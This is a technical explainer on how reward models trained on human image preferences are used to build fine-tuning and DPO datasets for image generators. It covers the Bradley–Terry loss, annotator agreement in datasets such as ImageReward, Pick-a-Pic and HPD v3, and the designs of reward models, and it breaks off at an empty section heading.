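# Using reward models to build fine-tuning and preference datasets for image and multimodal generators

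## How human choices between images become training data

A reward model for images is a neural network that predicts which pictures people prefer. It takes a written description (the prompt) and a picture, and returns a number. The higher the number, the more likely people are to choose that picture over another for the same prompt. To build training data, developers of image generators have a generator produce many pictures and score them all with the reward model. They then keep the best as examples for further training, or pair a good picture with a bad one so that the generator can learn from the difference. Developers of editing, video and sound systems use a similar procedure.

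This work comes late in a generator's training. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture), describes the standard order for large models: pre-training on a very large collection, then supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on selected good examples, then alignment with human preferences.

### How a generator turns noise into a picture

Most of these generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models, which are closely related. During training, a program mixes random noise into a finished picture, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide the picture completely, and the network learns to estimate the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and repeatedly estimate the noise and remove some of it until a clean picture is left. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the early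 steps as setting the overall structure and the later ones as adding fine detail. The first diffusion models typically needed 1,000 steps. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, ran the open generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 40.

The ordinary training loss of a diffusion model is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2,\qquad x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\epsilon .$$

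Here $x_0$ is the finished picture, $c$ is its prompt, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $t$ is the noise level, which sets the proportions $\alpha_t$ of picture and $\sigma_t$ of noise in the mixture $x_t$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the mixture, the noise level and the prompt as input. The loss is the squared difference between the added noise and the network's estimate of it, averaged over pictures, noise levels and random draws of noise. Many combinations of picture and noise could have produced the same mixture, so the best possible network returns the average of the possible noises. In flow matching, the network estimates the direction from the noise to the picture, $x_0-\epsilon$, and the loss is again a squared error, as *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) describes.

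This formula doesn't depend on whether anybody likes the picture. A careless snapshot in the training collection counts as much as a good photograph. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traces several common faults of the generators of that time (wrong numbers of objects, distorted limbs, unattractive compositions) to this gap between the training collection and what users ask for. Generators have improved a great deal since, but the pre-training loss still has no term for taste, so that information has to come from people.

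### From prompts to a reward model

To collect preference data, Xu and colleagues chose 10,000 varied prompts from a public collection of real users' requests. Each prompt came with 4 to 9 generated images. Annotators first rated every image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the images for that prompt from best to worst. Each ranking can be split into pairs, so four images without ties give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Two months of annotation produced 136,892 valid pairs over 8,878 prompts.

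The reward model then learns to reproduce these choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of one image beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} .$$

Equal scores give each image a one-half probability of being chosen, and the higher-scoring image's probability approaches 1 as the difference grows. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Lai and colleagues show that the correction for each pair is proportional to the error in the predicted probability. If the model gave an image a 91% chance of being chosen and people chose it, the correction is small (0.09). If they chose the other image, the correction is about ten times as large (0.91) and in the opposite direction.

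The formula uses only the difference between two images' scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt would change no prediction. People compare only images made from the same prompt, so nothing in the loss makes a portrait that scores 1.2 as good as a street scene that scores 1.2. Building a dataset from the best image for each prompt is therefore safer than keeping every image above a fixed score.

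### Four images and two datasets

Suppose a developer gives a generator a new prompt, "a red kettle to the left of two blue cups", and samples four images that no person has seen. The reward model scores them 1.2, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.1.

| Image | Score | Predicted chance that people prefer A | SFT set | DPO set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | – | in | winner |
| B | 0.4 | 0.69 | out | out |
| C | −0.3 | 0.82 | out | out |
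| D | −1.1 | 0.91 | out | loser |

The SFT set keeps image A and its prompt and leaves out the other three images, so the acceptance rate, the share of outputs that pass the selection rule, is one in four. Fine-tuning then applies the ordinary loss given above with A as the finished picture, and the generator learns to produce more images like it. This does not always improve generation. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes several attempts at a related recipe, in which an image that had passed the system's own critique became the training target for its original prompt, and none of them improved generation.

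The second dataset, for direct preference optimisation (DPO), holds preference pairs, each with two outputs for the same prompt, one marked winner and the other loser. Here A is the winner and D the loser. The margin, the difference between their scores, is 2.3, which gives the probability of 0.91. DPO adds noise to both images and compares how well two networks estimate that noise, the generator in training and a frozen copy of it, the reference model. The loss falls when the generator improves on the reference model by more for A than for D. Wallace, Dang and colleagues introduced this version for diffusion models in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Plain DPO does not use the scores once the pair is in the file, so a pair with a margin of 2.3 counts the same as one with a margin of 0.1.

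Pairing the first image with the last makes the label more reliable because the margin between them is wide. If the reward model's probabilities are right, people would overturn the label on about 9 in 100 such pairs, against 31 in 100 if the developer paired A with B. But A and D probably differ in many ways at once (lighting, style, sharpness, the number of cups), and the pair doesn't show which difference mattered. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that ranking large pools of images with automatic evaluators scales well but gives little control over how the rejected images differ from the preferred ones.

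*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) uses another rule, based on a model that can both compare and score candidates. The model first picks a winner from each pair of candidates, and the winners go in one list and the losers in another. Both lists are then filtered by score to form the final pair.

Training often continues after DPO. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes training Tencent's large image generator with SFT, then DPO, and then several stages that score newly generated images during training. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives a reason for such an order. DPO on a fixed dataset takes relatively little compute at large scale, so the LongCat-Image team used it for most of its preference training and kept the more compute-intensive methods for small refinements.

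### Why insert a reward model at all

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a reward model. In 2023, Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL directly on 851,293 human-labelled pairs, and people preferred the resulting version to the original 70% of the time on one set of test prompts. Developers have since applied preference training to much larger image and video models, including Stable Diffusion 3, HunyuanVideo and Wan, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026). A reward model between the people and the generator is an extra component that can go wrong, so its use needs to be justified.

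The plainest argument for labelling images with reward models is cost. In *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) put the cost of the human-labelled set that Wallace and colleagues used at nearly $50,000, and the cost of generating and machine-labelling a set of similar scale at about $200. The comparison somewhat understates the cost of machine labelling, since the reward models had themselves learned from human comparisons that somebody had paid for, but a developer can spread that one-time expense over any number of new datasets. The lower cost also makes larger datasets practical. A reward model can score sixteen candidates for each of a million prompts, which is more than people could look at.

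Human preference datasets also become outdated as generators improve. The images in the set that Karthik and colleagues priced were 512 pixels square, when most new generators already produced images 1,024 pixels square. When Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned on only the winners from that set, the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved, but Stable Diffusion XL got worse with any amount of this training. They attribute this to Stable Diffusion XL's own images already being better than the winners. Both generators are long out of date, but any new release can likewise produce better images than those in an old dataset. With a reward model, a developer can generate new candidates with the latest generator and label them the same day.

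The reward model becomes outdated too, though more slowly, because it learned from comparisons between older images. *HPSv3* (2025) names outdated generators as a main weakness of earlier preference benchmarks, and addresses it with 1.17 million new human choices, using 9 to 19 annotators for each. People's tastes also change. *Fine-T2I* (2026) notes that a few years ago people often preferred highly stylised images, and that they now prefer photorealistic ones. A reward model that learned the old taste will keep applying it to new images until someone retrains it.

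The argument against using a reward model to choose between images is that its mistakes enter the data as if they were human judgements. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, gave reward models an image with one true and one false description and checked which description scored higher. On two tests of spatial relations, four widely used older models were right between 49% and 54% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A newer and much larger model scored 79% and 86%, but the vision-language model its developers had started from scored 89% and 97%, so training on human preferences had made it worse at this task.

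In the example of the kettle and the cups, suppose image A is attractive but has the kettle on the right, and image D is drab but correct. A reward model that cannot distinguish left from right may well give A the top score. The SFT set then includes an incorrect image as an example to imitate, and the DPO pair trains the generator away from the correct one. The test by Su and colleagues shows that some common scorers lack an ability this task requires. It does not show how often such errors occur, because in a real dataset the image varies and the prompt stays fixed.

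### Other uses of the same scores

Reward models have uses besides building datasets, and results for one use do not necessarily hold for another.

A developer can use the scores during generation without changing the generator. In best-of-N sampling, the developer generates N images for the prompt, shows the user the one with the highest score, and discards the rest. In the example, the user would see image A. The same selection method fills the SFT set, but best-of-N doesn't train the generator on the selected images, so the next request requires N images again.

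Another method is to back-propagate through the reward model. The reward model is a differentiable function of the image, so software can calculate how each small change in the image would change the score and use this to update the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues introduced one such method in 2023 because they thought filtered datasets were too indirect and expected only mild gains from them. Their scores did not reliably separate good images from bad until about step 30 of the 40 denoising steps, so they applied the reward at a random step after that point. Karthik and colleagues object that the method takes a lot of computation and is open to reward hacking, where the score rises but the images do not improve. Gradient-based methods are still used, including in one of the later training stages of HunyuanImage 3.0.

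Online reinforcement learning also changes the generator, but it needs only the scores, not their gradients. At every step the generator produces new images, the reward model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the reference model. Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, describe a common variant that judges each image against others from the same prompt. The four scores above average 0.05, so A and B would become more likely and C and D less likely. The developer uses all four images for the update, then discards them and generates new ones, which keeps the data on-policy, meaning that it always comes from the current version of the generator. Lai and colleagues point out that every update therefore needs fresh samples. *Lens* (2026) calls DPO-style methods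 relatively simple and stable. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) nonetheless applies online training to two of the strongest open generators, Ideogram 4 and the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2 [dev].

Bhatnagar compared best-of-N with online reinforcement learning on 398 prompts. One image from the trained generator was correct more often than the best of 16 from the untrained one. The gap was 9.3 percentage points when two automatic judges both had to pass an image, and about 6 points when people judged. Best-of-16 uses about sixteen times as much compute per prompt, so the trained generator would save enough to offset 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. The training reward was an automatic check of objects, counts, colours and positions, so the figures may not hold for a reward model that predicts human taste.

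Unlike all three, dataset-building produces a file. Developers can inspect it, remove bad examples, publish it, or train a different generator on it. The file also stays fixed while the generator changes.

### The kinds of evidence

Annotation studies measure what people choose and how often they agree. Their data limits what a reward model could learn, but the studies don't involve training a generator. Tests of reward models compare predictions with new human choices. High average accuracy on these tests is encouraging but not sufficient, because a selection rule keeps only the images with extreme scores, and a model can be right on most pairs but wrong about the images it scores highest.

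Given assumptions such as Bradley–Terry, theory can establish exactly what a selection rule or the DPO loss does to a generator, but real annotators and generators may not meet those assumptions. Attributing an improvement to the data requires a controlled experiment, in which researchers change one thing (pairing A with B instead of D, for instance) and hold the generator, the prompts and the amount of training fixed. Even then, the result is established only for the generators tested, which are often small or old, and it depends on the judge. In Bhatnagar's first check with human labellers, a detector similar to the training reward measured a gap nearly twice as large as the one people saw, while a vision-language model detected none. An experiment that measures success with the same reward model that chose the data provides even weaker evidence.

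Audits check finished datasets and generators for bias, inflated scores and lost variety. They can show that a fault is present, but seldom which step caused it. Only companies' reports on their own systems show these methods at full commercial scale. These reports are good evidence of what builders chose to do, but not of what each choice contributed, because builders usually change the data, the reward models and the training method all at once.

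## What annotators are asked and how far they agree

A reward model learns from recorded choices, so it matters who made them, which images they saw and what question they answered. The main open datasets of judgements on generated images differ on all three points.

### Ways of collecting judgements

For the ImageReward dataset, Xu and colleagues hired annotators through a labelling company, trained them with a written guide, and rejected applicants whose test answers agreed too little with those of the researchers and other annotators. The annotators dragged the images for each prompt into five slots, from best to worst, with at most two images tied in a slot. When criteria conflicted, the guide usually gave more weight to freedom from distortion and harmful content than to a close match to the prompt, so the rankings reflect the researchers' priorities as well as the annotators' tastes.

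*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) relied on volunteers instead, who generated images from their own prompts in a web application. The application showed two images, and the user clicked the better one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one, and the comparisons continued until the user changed the prompt. In a pilot, this layout produced more engagement and more agreement than showing either two or four images without a tie option. The users knew what they had hoped to see, which a hired annotator can only guess from the prompt. But they were untrained, and Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that some may have chosen carelessly. HPD v1, an earlier and smaller dataset from *Human Preference Score* (2023), consists of choices that users of Stability AI's Discord channel had already made.

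These early datasets drew almost entirely on Stable Diffusion and its variants. For HPD v2, the dataset introduced in *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) therefore had annotators rank images that several different generators had made from the same prompt, sometimes alongside a real photograph. *HPSv3* introduced its successor, HPD v3, which adds newer generators, about 58,000 high-quality photographs, and 331,955 images from the commercial generator Midjourney, whose users had already picked favourites. For the other new pairs, hired annotators chose one of two images. To qualify, they had to judge at least 16 of 20 test pairs correctly, drawn from a set that 20 professional artists had judged.

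None of these choices records why an image lost. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced RichHF-18K, a dataset for which three people examined each image on its own. The annotators marked the points where something looked implausible or contradicted the prompt, and clicked on the words in the prompt that the image misrepresented or left out. They also scored each image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. The researchers averaged the scores and settled disagreements about words by majority vote.

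*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang et al., 2024) broke quality down further. Annotators rated each image on graded scales, such as one for hands that runs from "perfect" to "serious errors", and the team converted the scales into yes/no questions. There are 61 questions for still images, but annotators make fewer than 61 separate judgements because one rating can answer several questions. Rating the hands as perfect, for example, answers five. An automatic model answers the one question about whether the image matches the prompt.

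| Dataset | Source of prompts | Source of images | People per item | Ties | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | Users' prompts from the public collection DiffusionDB | Stable Diffusion, from the same collection | 1, plus an inspector | Up to two images per slot | 136,892 pairs |
| HPD v1 | Discord users | Stable Diffusion | 1 user | No | About 25,000 choices |
| Pick-a-Pic, first version | Users of the application | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL variants, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 1 user | Yes | 583,747 training pairs |
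| HPD v2 | DiffusionDB prompts rewritten by ChatGPT; photo captions | 9 generators; photographs | 1 for training, 10 for testing | No | 798,090 choices |
| HPD v3 | HPD v2; Midjourney users; captions of photographs | 16 generators; photographs | 9 to 19, or 1 Midjourney user | No | 1.17 million comparisons |
| RichHF-18K | Pick-a-Pic | Pick-a-Pic, mostly photorealistic | 3 | Scores, not choices | 18,000 images |
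| VisionReward, still images | ImageRewardDB, Pick-a-Pic, HPD v2 | The same three datasets | – | Scales, not choices | 48,000 images, 3 million answers |

Published dataset sizes can be confusing because they count different things. Each of the 1.08 million "text-image pairs" in HPD v3 is one image with its prompt, not two images to compare. In HPD v2, one person's ranking of four images counts as six choices. "Expert" is also a loose term. The "expert comparisons" in ImageReward came from trained contractors. Wu and colleagues list their annotators as experts in one table but elsewhere describe them as average people without special training in art. The "experts" in *Pick-a-Pic* were friends and colleagues of the research team.

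### How far people agree

People agree on which of two images is better more often than chance, but not by much when the images are of similar quality. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues compared judgements on 778 pairs from 40 prompts. Two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An annotator and a researcher also agreed 65.3% of the time, and two researchers agreed 71.2% of the time. The figure for researchers varied by 11 points either way, so they may not have been more consistent than the annotators.

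In HPD v2, agreement between annotators depended heavily on which images they compared. Wu and colleagues had ten people rank the images in every test group and calculated agreement separately for each pair of image sources. Agreement was 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against its predecessor, version 1.4. In dataset building, the candidates for a prompt often come from a single generator, so agreement on the pairs a reward model has to judge is probably closer to 65% than to 93%.

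In *Pick-a-Pic*, outsiders tried to predict what the prompt's writer had chosen. They scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing, on a measure that gives half a point when only one of the two people declares a tie. Kirstain and colleagues point out that the outsiders did not know what the writer had in mind. So some of the shortfall comes from missing information rather than different taste.

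*HPSv3* reports an average "convergence" of 76.5% for HPD v3 and 59.9% for HPD v2, and 80% for the artists who judged the qualifying set. It treats the higher figure for HPD v3 as a sign of better construction. Better construction may explain part of the difference, but HPD v3 also covers a wider range of quality, from early Stable Diffusion to professional photographs, and annotators agree more easily when the two images differ more in quality. The measure also seems to differ from ordinary pairwise agreement, since a plain average over all the source pairs that Wu and colleagues published for HPD v2 is about 78%, far above 59.9%.

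Agreement figures for scores and yes/no questions look better than these but are hard to compare with them. Liang and colleagues report that in RichHF-18K, all three annotators gave the same score for about 25% of images and scores within one point of each other for about 85%. Most scores fall near the middle of the five-point scale, so agreement within one point is easy to reach. For VisionReward, Xu and colleagues report 89.29% consistency on yes/no answers. Many of those questions have the same answer for nearly every image, such as whether the image avoids being completely blurry. Two people who answered yes at random 95% of the time, without looking, would agree on 90.5% of images.

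Cohen's kappa and related statistics correct for chance agreement. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) used such a measure for three annotators who compared grids of images from two systems. Kappa for which grid was better was 0.62 and 0.56 on two sets of photo captions, but 0.41 on a third set of prompts. The task was the same for all three sets, so the prompts alone can make a large difference. Kappa for the third set fell to 0.33 when the annotators also had to agree on how much better the grid was.

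### Why agreement limits what a test can show

Suppose that 80% of people prefer image A to image B. A reward model gives everyone the same answer, so it does best by choosing A, which matches a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. Two randomly chosen people will agree only 68% of the time, because there is a 64% chance that both prefer A and a 4% chance that both prefer B. A model can therefore predict people's choices better than another person does just by picking the image that most people prefer. This may help explain why the reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic scored 70.5% against the outsiders' 68.0%, a result that Kirstain and colleagues call superhuman.

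Real datasets mix easy and contested pairs. If $A$ is the average agreement between two people, the highest accuracy that any model could reach at predicting one person's choice lies in this range:

$$A\;\le\;\text{best possible accuracy}\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{2A-1}\right).$$

Given the 65.3% agreement between ImageReward's annotators, the highest score a model could achieve is between 65.3% and 77.7%. The maximum is 65.3% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others, and 77.7% if every pair is equally contested. The ImageReward model scored 65.14% on its own test, so it could have been roughly at its maximum or more than 12 points below it. The test prompts came from annotators who agreed more closely with the researchers, which probably raises the maximum somewhat. A test with only one judgement per pair cannot separate the model's errors from differences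 of taste.

Collecting more judgements per pair makes the majority label more reliable. If 80% of people prefer A, the majority among nine of them will prefer A about 98% of the time, and a good model can score close to that. At 60%, the majority of nine will prefer A only about 73% of the time. HPD v3 has 9 to 19 people judge each pair, so it can test models much more precisely than most earlier datasets, but the test measures how well a model predicts the majority's choice rather than one person's. Of the annotated pairs, *HPSv3* trained only on those with a confidence level above 95%, so that part of its training data left out the pairs on which people were most divided.

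Some of the disagreement is stable and may be predictable. Pick-a-Pic includes anonymous user identifiers, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used them to fit separate rewards for the 631 people with the most comparisons, holding back 50 pairs from each person for testing. A model that is told whose choice it is predicting is not subject to the ceiling above.

### How the design shapes the data

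Prompts from real users reflect the fashions of a particular community. Wu and colleagues found the name of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski in about 15% of DiffusionDB prompts, and "artstation", a portfolio site for digital artists, in 28.5%. Some prompts combined contradictory styles, which makes it hard for an annotator to say whether an image matches. The team had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as clear sentences with fewer style words. This removed many of the contradictions, but also some of what users had asked for. For example, the rewritten version of a request for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting does not mention painting.

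Users also repeat prompts. Wu and colleagues calculated that the 4.7% of distinct Pick-a-Pic prompts that occur more than 50 times account for 34.9% of the examples. A reward model trained on the raw data would learn a great deal about a few subjects. Kirstain and colleagues blocked prompts containing certain phrases and banned users who generated sexual or otherwise unsafe content, but they acknowledge that some of this content remains. In HPD v2, rewriting prompts with ChatGPT greatly reduced the number that scored high for such content.

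The age of the generators determines which faults people could judge. When Liang and colleagues examined Pick-a-Pic images in 2023, only about 10% were free of visible flaws such as extra fingers or floating objects. In many comparisons from that period, people could reject the image with the worse flaw. Those choices are weak evidence of which image people would prefer when both are clean but differ in composition or in a detail of the prompt. Such pairs are more common now that generators have improved.

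HPD v2 included no generator newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the generators that HPD v3 added in 2025, including FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, are now old too. *HPSv3* also took nearly half of its 1.5 million training pairs from HPD v2, Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward. Old comparisons are still used directly as well. *FestDPO* (2026), a study of preference training for fast generators, lists the second version of Pick-a-Pic among its datasets, the same human-labelled pairs that Wallace and colleagues used in 2023.

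When annotators make a single overall choice, they judge an image's beauty and its match to the prompt together. Annotators for HPD v3 were told to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, among other things, and "do not only consider the text and image correlation". In the earlier example of the kettle and the cups, an annotator following these instructions could still choose the attractive image with the kettle on the wrong side. The label would correctly record the annotator's preference but be a poor guide to which image followed the prompt. Annotators may also work too quickly to count objects or check positions. In two sample items from the dataset's supplement, they took 9.6 and 5.7 seconds on average.

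Asking separate questions avoids some of this. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) criticises HPD v1 and v2 for focusing on overall preference, and its own dataset also records choices on aesthetics, detail and match to the prompt. But DPO needs one winner and one loser for each pair, so someone still has to decide how to handle conflicting answers.

### Reducing several criteria to one label

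For *LIVS*, a dataset of urban images, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked with 30 community organisations in Montreal to define a good public space. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which they merged into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Eighteen people then compared images that Stable Diffusion XL had made of places such as parks and streets. For each pair, they saw three of the six criteria, chosen at random, and moved a slider towards the image that was better on each one, or left it in the centre. They were asked for their personal perspective, with a suggested time of 15 to 30 seconds per comparison. The dataset has 37,710 comparisons over 13,462 images.

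To make preference pairs for DPO, the team turned the slider positions into votes. If an annotator preferred the left image for safety and comfort and the right one for inclusivity, the left image became the winner. The label can therefore depend on which three criteria the annotator saw. Suppose the left image is better on four of the six criteria and the right image on the other two. There are 20 ways to draw three criteria from six, and the right image wins in 4 of them. If each image is better on three criteria, each wins in 10 of the 20 draws. The finished file records these labels the same way as unanimous ones.

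The team did not use the neutral answers. Participants found inclusivity more subjective than the other criteria and often left its slider in the centre, so it had less influence on the final labels than comfort or invitingness. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, reports a similar pattern from other studies in which Montreal residents judged images of streets. Residents agreed more on some easily visible qualities than on social ones such as inclusivity. Group discussion increased agreement on some criteria but did not remove the differences. Mushkani argues that such disagreement should be documented rather than treated as noise. A dataset could do this by keeping every answer alongside the final label.

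Mushkani and colleagues also trained a generator on their annotators' labels, because agreement between annotators does not establish whether the labels will improve one. In about 2,100 new comparisons, participants preferred the trained version of Stable Diffusion XL 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. This suggests a modest improvement for the people whose community had defined the criteria. The test does not show whether the voting rule helped, because it included no version trained on the same comparisons with a different rule. The team also trained versions on single criteria. In one published example, the version trained on the accessibility labels added more stairs to a shopping mall, although the prompt asked for wide aisles, ramps and accessible restrooms.

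## Training reward models and testing them on new human choices

A developer can train a reward model to reproduce recorded human choices, then test it on choices held out of training.

### The pairwise loss and one update

Take one recorded comparison, with winner $x_w$ and loser $x_l$ for the same prompt. The reward model has weights $\theta$ and gives the two images the scores $r_w$ and $r_l$, so the margin is $d=r_w-r_l$. The margin is negative if the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the recorded choice is $\sigma(d)=1/(1+e^{-d})$. If the $N$ choices in a dataset are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of these terms. Making that product as large as possible is the same as making the average negative logarithm as small as possible, which gives the loss:

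$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\sigma(d_i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\!\left(1+e^{-d_i}\right).$$

Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward with this loss. PickScore (the reward model from *Pick-a-Pic*) and HPSv2 (from *Human Preference Score v2*) use the same loss written in a different form, as *HPSv3* points out. Their form turns the two scores into shares, such as $e^{r_w}/(e^{r_w}+e^{r_l})$ for the winner, and measures how far the shares are from the label. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by $e^{r_w}$ gives $\sigma(d)$ again.

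For a single pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $-(1-\sigma(d))$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ is therefore

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta+\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta r_w-\nabla_\theta r_l\big).$$

In the earlier kettle and cups example, image B scored 0.4 and image C scored −0.3. Suppose a person now chooses C. The margin is −0.7, the model's predicted probability for this choice is 0.33, and the loss is 1.10. If the step could move the two scores directly, with $\eta=0.1$, C would rise by 0.067 and B would fall by the same amount, and the predicted probability of choosing C would go from 0.33 to 0.36. In a real network, the step changes weights that all images share, so any image with the features that distinguish C from B will score higher too. This lets the model generalise to new images, but it also teaches shortcuts. If winners in the data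 happen to have stronger colours, strong colours will raise any image's score.

If many people judge the same pair and 80% of them prefer one image, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(d)=0.8$, a margin of about 1.39. With a single label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and only conflicting labels on similar pairs or limits on the training limit the margin. Xu and colleagues found that ImageReward overfitted quickly, and they got their best accuracy by freezing 70% of the transformer layers.

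Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a stronger form of the problem in *Think Before You Score*, where they used the Bradley–Terry probability as a reward for a model with a bounded score scale. The scores of preferred images rose towards the top of the scale, and those of rejected images fell towards the bottom. Such a model would give a dataset builder wide margins on almost every pair, including pairs that people find hard to separate.

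### Scores from image-text encoders

The early reward models adapt networks that had already learned to match images with captions. CLIP, the best known of these networks, has one encoder for images and one for text. Each produces a list of numbers, and the similarity of the two lists indicates how well the image fits the text. PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices, so that the similarity reflects preference as well as fit.

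ImageReward starts from BLIP, a network whose text encoder uses features of the image as it processes the prompt. A small network on top, the score head, turns the combined features into one number. Xu and colleagues also put a score head on CLIP and trained it in a similar way. It reached 63.0% accuracy on their test, compared with 65.1% for BLIP. Increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised BLIP's accuracy only modestly, from 63.1% to 65.1%.

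### A score with its uncertainty

HPSv3 replaces the encoder with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. Its score head outputs two numbers for each image, a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and the score is a normal distribution with that mean and spread. To predict a choice, the model averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both distributions. A standard approximation shows the effect:

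$$P(\text{1 beats 2})\;\approx\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}(s_1^2+s_2^2)}}\right).$$

A difference in means of 2.3 gives a probability of 0.91 when both spreads are zero, but only 0.80 when both are 1.5. If the label contradicts the prediction, the loss is 2.4 with zero spreads and 1.6 with the wider ones. The model can therefore give a disputed pair a wide spread, so that a careless label on that pair changes the weights less.

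The uncertainty loss contributed less than the larger network. With the same backbone, it raised accuracy on the HPD v3 test from 76.3% to 76.9%, and on Pick-a-Pic from 70.6% to 72.8%. Replacing the seven-billion-parameter backbone with a two-billion-parameter one lowered HPD v3 accuracy to 66.3%, and CLIP reached 63.5%. The team shrank all training images to 448 pixels, so the model may miss small flaws in large pictures.

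### A checklist with learned weights

VisionReward, the source of the yes/no questions described in the previous section, computes its score from the answers. If $a_k$ is the answer to question $k$, coded as a number, the score is the weighted sum $r=\sum_k w_k a_k$, with weights learned from human choices. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, the margin becomes

$$d=\sum_k w_k\left(a_k^{\,w}-a_k^{\,l}\right),$$

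where the superscripts mark the winner's and the loser's answers. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression, and a developer can read off how much each question counts. Questions with the same answer for both images drop out of the sum. Suppose images A and D both have intact hands, sharp focus and plausible light, and differ only in whether the kettle is on the left. The whole comparison then rests on the one question about the prompt. Two good images can also have identical answers to every question, and the score then gives no preference at all.

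### Judges that generate reasons before a score

Several models from 2026 generate a written explanation before a score. Most preference datasets don't record reasons, so the developers had to get the explanations from a larger model.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, did this in three phases:

1. They gave the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-32B two images, the prompt and the human choice, and had it generate a justification. This covered the match to the prompt, physical and visual quality, any text in the image and, for edits, faithfulness to the source picture.
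2. They removed the human choice, kept the justification, and checked whether the same model could recover the choice from it. About 72% of the justifications passed.
3. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to produce the justification and the verdict without access to the human choice.

To get a score for a single image, they also had the large model rate each image alone from 1 to 4 on each aspect, with the justification as a hint, and trained the small model on those ratings. The check in the second phase is weaker than it looks because the required format already includes scores and a winner for each aspect. A justification can therefore lead back to the right choice even if it names a flaw that is not in the picture.

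Bai and colleagues' Thinking Reward Model first generates a list of criteria for each image under three headings (match to the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics). It then answers yes or no for each criterion, summarises the results under each heading, and gives a score. For the kettle prompt, the list might include the number of cups, the colour of each object and the position of the kettle. The team fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter vision-language model on about 48,000 worked examples of generated and edited images. A larger model drafted the examples, and human experts corrected them.

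The team then trained the model further on about 4,000 preference pairs, with a reward designed to avoid the drift towards extreme scores. The model evaluated each image eight times. An evaluation of the preferred image received a reward if its score was above the rejected image's average by at least a set margin, and an evaluation of the rejected image received one if its score was below the preferred image's average by at least the same margin. A larger gap did not increase the reward.

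*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes two images at once. It generates criteria for the prompt with weights that add up to 1, scores each image from 0 to 4 on every criterion, and picks the image with the higher weighted total. Totals from different comparisons can't be compared directly, because each pair may produce different criteria and weights. Finding the best of 16 candidates this way takes at least 15 comparisons, while a model that scores images individually needs 16 scores, which also give a full ranking.

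Vision-language models that compare two images can also change their answer when the images swap places. Bai and colleagues tested three general models on pairs of edited images, showing each pair in both orders. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the same image both times for 55.9% of the pairs, and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so for 74.6%. A developer labelling pairs this way should run both orders and drop the pairs with conflicting answers.

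### Scores from the generator's own features

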